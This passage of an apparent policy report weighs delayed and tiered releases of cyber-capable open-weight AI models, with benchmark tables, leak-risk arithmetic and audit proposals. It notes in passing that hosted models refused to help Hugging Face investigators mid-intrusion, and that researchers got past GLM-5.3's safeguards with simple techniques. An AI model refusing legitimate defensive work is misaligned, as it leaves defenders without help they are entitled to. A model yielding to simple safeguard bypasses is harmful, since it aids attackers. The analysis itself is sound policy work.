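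The best head start for Mythos Preview was 24 weeks when the players fought over two flaws and 12 weeks when they fought over one. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates of κ, a head start of some length was the best choice in 80% to 95% of trials, depending on the model. But those estimates are judgments that five GPT-5.1 personas, including a "compliance officer" and a malware expert, made from benchmark results, rather than measurements. The best length also depends on how much the delay costs the lab, which nobody could work out from public data.

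The game also has only one defender, who protects everybody. In practice, only selected defenders get a head start, and a hospital outside the program waits as long as the attacker does. The game's attacker also can't steal the model or download a rival's. Commey allows for such substitutes and gives an example in which attackers take three months on average to find one, while defenders need two years to finish their repairs. A head start then succeeds about 11% of the time, whether it lasts one year or indefinitely.

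### Short announced delays

| Model | Announced | Wait for the weights | Who could use the model meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, largest version | February 2019 | 264 days | A few research partners |
| Kimi K3 | July 16, 2026 | 11 days | Moonshot's hosted customers |
| GLM-5.3 | August 14, 2026 | 14 days | Z.ai's hosted customers and security partners |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 24, 2026 | 12 days (promised by November 4, published November 5) | Moonshot's hosted customers |

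OpenAI released smaller versions of GPT-2 in stages while it held back the largest. In August 2019, two Brown University students published their own copy of the largest version, which ended the delay for anyone willing to use it. OpenAI released the original more than two months later.

Z.ai gave defenders more help during its delay. Subscriptions that included GLM-5.3 started at $18 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so a small firm could use the model right away if it was free to send its code to Z.ai. Attackers could subscribe too, but Z.ai restricted the most sensitive exploit features to vetted partners, as eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports. ChinaTechNews' *Chinese AI Giant Zhipu Unveils GLM-5.3* (2026) names two universities and six security companies that tested the model with Z.ai, all of them Chinese.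 According to Axios, Z.ai also offered to scan open-source projects at their maintainers' request, which could help volunteers who would never qualify as security partners.

Z.ai announced on the first day of the delay that its models had already found 2,436 flaws in 269 projects, so some defenders had a head start of more than two weeks. But two weeks is little time to install fixes. With the values in Commey's main example, fast defenders have a 54% chance of finishing first in a 144-day window and a 9% chance in a 14-day one. Z.ai said it would use the delay to test and strengthen its safeguards, but Fasano and colleagues later got past them with simple techniques.

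How much the delay withheld depends on what people could already download. Z.ai compared GLM-5.3 with two such models in its model card, the technical summary published with the weights:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym (finding known flaws) | 84.5% | 80.0% | 77.2% |
| ExploitBench (writing exploits) | 54.4% | 32.2% | 24.4% |
| ExploitGym (exploits completed in six hours, out of 869 tasks) | 130 | 70 | 39 |

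Kimi K3 was almost as good at finding flaws, so the delay withheld little of that skill from anyone who could run Kimi K3. It withheld much more of the ability to write exploits. The American and British AI institutes had tested Kimi K3 together in July, and it failed to run code of its choice on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws. Defenders also write exploits to prove that a flaw is real, but they can fix many flaws without one, while an attacker can't do much without one. The delay therefore probably hindered attackers more than defenders for those two weeks. It would have hindered attackers hardly at all if Moonshot had already published a model equally good at writing exploits.

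While Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of the full 753-billion-parameter model, it published those of GLM-5.3 Flash, a smaller version with 320 billion parameters.

Moonshot tried to limit what attackers could do with Kimi K3.1 Pro as well as delay their access to it. It reduced the model's offensive hacking ability before releasing the weights, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). If the reduction works, it lasts longer than any delay, but defenders lose the ability too. Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, noted that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights came out. Anyone with the weights can also try to train the ability back in, as researchers did with the biological model Evo 2.

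Delaying a closed model makes ordinary defenders wait along with attackers, because they can't subscribe to it until it is released. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed its latest model by six weeks in November 2026 to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking, and that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the wait could be longer. By contrast, when Z.ai withheld only the weights, most defenders could use the hosted model in the meantime.

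### Releasing by tested risk

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) proposes that developers test each model against specific threats and make it as open as the results justify. Most models would stay freely downloadable. If a model exceeded a safety threshold but was clearly useful to science, only researchers with checked credentials could download it. Others could experiment with it in a "sandbox", an isolated environment that doesn't give them the raw weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any form of open release.

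Thinking Machines Lab, which publishes the Inkling models, follows a similar principle. *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) describes how the lab asks whether a model is safe and whether the world is ready for it, then chooses the most open option the evidence supports. Asking about readiness is useful because release then depends partly on what defenders have done.

Below the threshold, this arrangement delays nobody. Above it, the arrangement serves interpretability researchers well, because they need the weights and have the credentials to get them. A hospital's security team or a volunteer maintainer might not qualify as a researcher, and would then depend on hosted access or someone else's fixes.

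Zhang reports that David Krueger, a machine learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but not that it is safe. A developer relying on these tests could therefore place a dangerous model in the open tier without knowing it.

Developers also set their own thresholds, so one can release a capability that another withholds. Özcan and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, a closed model that the company flagged in 2025 for possible help with biological and other weapons. DeepSeek's open-weight R1 did better on general benchmarks, but that doesn't show it was equally helpful to someone making a weapon, just as Kimi K3's skill at finding flaws didn't make it good at exploits. To decide whether its own delay still matters, a developer has to compare the models on the dangerous skill.

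License terms can't do much to delay attackers. Meta's license prohibited military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models. GLM-5.3's license requires a security review only from organizations that have more than $10 billion in annual revenue and want to offer the model to others as a service, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重* (2026), so the requirement would not apply to ransomware gangs.

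### Weights under contract

A developer can also give the weights to vetted defenders or researchers who sign a contract. Özcan and colleagues point to two medical databases, dbGaP and UK Biobank, that share sensitive data with approved researchers who agree to protect it. The contract gives recipients a reason to be careful and lets the developer take action against anyone who breaks it. But it can't undo a leak like the one that made Meta's first LLaMA model public.

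The chance of a leak grows with the number of copies. Suppose each organization has a 0.5% chance (an invented figure) of leaking its copy in a given month. With 10 organizations, the chance that at least one leaks the model that month is about 5%. With 200, about as many as joined Project Glasswing, it is 63%. Glasswing's members use a hosted model, so they have no copy to leak.

Contracts therefore suit work that needs the weights and involves few people. A dozen interpretability labs could study a model for six months with a modest risk of a leak, while attackers still had to wait. The risk would be much higher if thousands of hospitals had copies. Large security firms would be obvious choices for a limited release, but they often have good hosted access already. A developer might help more defenders by choosing organizations that write fixes for everyone else, such as the maintainers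 of widely used libraries.

If another developer publishes equivalent weights, the contracts no longer delay attackers, but they may still help researchers who want to study that particular model.

### Help during an emergency

Investigators need help most when an intruder is already inside a network, which is when hosted models refused to help Hugging Face. Commey suggests that providers create an emergency mode for incident responders whose identity they have checked. Each approval would cover a single case, and responders would work in an isolated workspace. The provider would keep logs that nobody could secretly alter and review them afterward.

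This arrangement could reach small organizations if national response teams and local security firms registered in advance. A hospital with no security staff could then call one of them. Approving a case would also have to take far less than the two days Anthropic allows for verification.

An attacker might pose as a responder or steal a real one's login, so Commey wants providers to test the system against stolen credentials. An attacker who got through would have a capable model with fewer safeguards, but this would be less useful than a private copy of the weights because access would cover only one case and the provider would keep a record. Commey doesn't report a trial of such a mode, so it's unclear how often it would approve the wrong person or turn away the right one.

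Emergency access won't help an organization that can't send its logs to a provider. Commey suggests that the organization instead keep a fallback model on its own machines, one it has already checked. The developer doesn't have to publish that model, but each private copy adds to the risk of a leak. An older open-weight model avoids that risk because attackers already have it.

Hugging Face's investigation with GLM-5.2 is the best evidence for a fallback. Hardware is the main obstacle for smaller organizations. GLM-5.3 needs at least 217 gigabytes of memory, according to KIberblick, and most clinics have far less. A group of hospitals could share one installation if their rules allowed it, or a national response team could bring one to them.

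Both arrangements remain useful whatever other developers publish, because they make defenders faster without depending on attackers having to wait.

### Auditing a release decision

Commey proposes that a developer answer four questions before it claims that a delay buys time or that a release helps everyone:

1. Which groups will the decision affect?
2. What substitutes can each group get, and how soon?
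3. How much would release add to what each group could do by a particular date?
4. What protection will defenders have in place, and by when?

The term "attackers" needs careful definition because it could mean a state agency or a teenager. Zhang suggests describing each type of attacker by technical skill, subject knowledge, organization, equipment, money and time. Developers would write these descriptions before testing a model, so they couldn't adjust them to fit the results.

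The audit might work as follows for an imaginary model that writes exploits better than any open-weight model. The lab has to choose between publishing the weights now and waiting six months. The percentages are invented.

| Group | Likely substitute | Could use this skill within six months if the lab waits | Could use it within six months if the lab publishes now | Added by release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
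| State agencies | Stolen weights or their own model | 80% | 100% | 20 points |
| Opportunistic attackers | A rival's open release | 25% | 90% | 65 points |
| Software companies | Hosted access | 95% | 100% | 5 points |
| Hospitals that must keep data on-site | A private installation | 20% | 35% | 15 points |
| Outside interpretability labs | A research contract | 30% | 90% | 60 points |

Publishing the weights now would help opportunistic attackers and interpretability labs most. The developer could give nearly all the interpretability labs access through contracts, without helping the attackers. Hospitals would gain only 15 points from release because most of them couldn't run the model, so emergency access or a shared fallback would probably help them more. With those arrangements in place, a delay would mainly hinder opportunistic attackers. The reviewer would still have to estimate how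 much harm each group of attackers would do and how much protection each group of defenders would provide.

Commey would tie the length of the delay to completed work, such as tested patches and protected systems. Suppose the imaginary lab's early users find 1,000 serious flaws. The lab could promise to publish the weights once users have installed fixes for 900 of them, and to review the decision after six months in any case. If users have installed only 300 of the fixes by then but the work is going steadily, more time helps. If progress is slow because the maintainers don't have enough people, the lab should pay for more people before it asks for more time.

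Commey also lists events that should reopen the decision early: new foreign weights, a large fall in running costs, evidence that people are removing a model's safeguards, or a failure to deliver promised fixes. If a rival published a model in month three that wrote exploits equally well, the lab would have little reason to continue the delay, but most of the delay's benefit would remain if the rival's model matched the lab's only at finding flaws.

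A lab shouldn't be the only judge of its own audit. Commey notes that a company selling hosted access profits from restriction whether or not the delay improves security. A company that wants its model to become the industry standard benefits from release, even if misuse harms other people. No lab has all the evidence, since providers know how often they refuse legitimate requests, while maintainers and their users know when fixes are in place.

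### The six missing measurements

Commey identifies six quantities that nobody has measured. The right-hand column suggests how people could start recording them.

| Unmeasured quantity | A way to record it |
|---|---|
| How long sophisticated attackers take to get an adequate substitute by any route | Investigators note which model an intruder used, how the intruder got it and the earliest sign of its use |
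| How long different defenders take to get a substitute they may legally use, and what it costs | A fixed group of hospitals, small firms and maintainers logs the dates of application, approval, purchase and first use, along with the costs |
| How long it takes to get from access to tested, installed protection | Developers and maintainers date each stage for every flaw, including when half and then 90% of machines have the fix |
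| How many attackers only an easy public release enables, and how much harm they do | Researchers watch attacks on decoy computers before and after each release, and compare them with insurers' and police records |
| How much protection wider participation adds, and what attack costs compared with defense | A provider gives early access to randomly chosen projects and compares their installed fixes with other projects'; separate teams attack and repair the same flaws and record their costs |
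| How often providers block legitimate defensive work, how long an override takes, and whether sensitive data can stay inside the organization | Providers log refusals and appeals from verified users, who report when data rules stopped them; researchers run the same incident logs through hosted and local models |

A developer can begin with data on refusals and repair times, because providers and maintainers already have much of it. The White House's Gold Eagle initiative, announced in July 2026, could help provide the repair times. It collects flaws found with AI, checks them and passes them on to government agencies and operators of critical infrastructure, but its announcement included no figures for how quickly the flaws were fixed.

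The figures for attackers will be much less certain. A sudden rise in attacks after a release might have another cause, and intruders who run a model privately may leave no sign of which model they used. Giving randomly chosen projects early access would produce clearer evidence about defenders, but the other projects would have to wait for a model that might have found their flaws.
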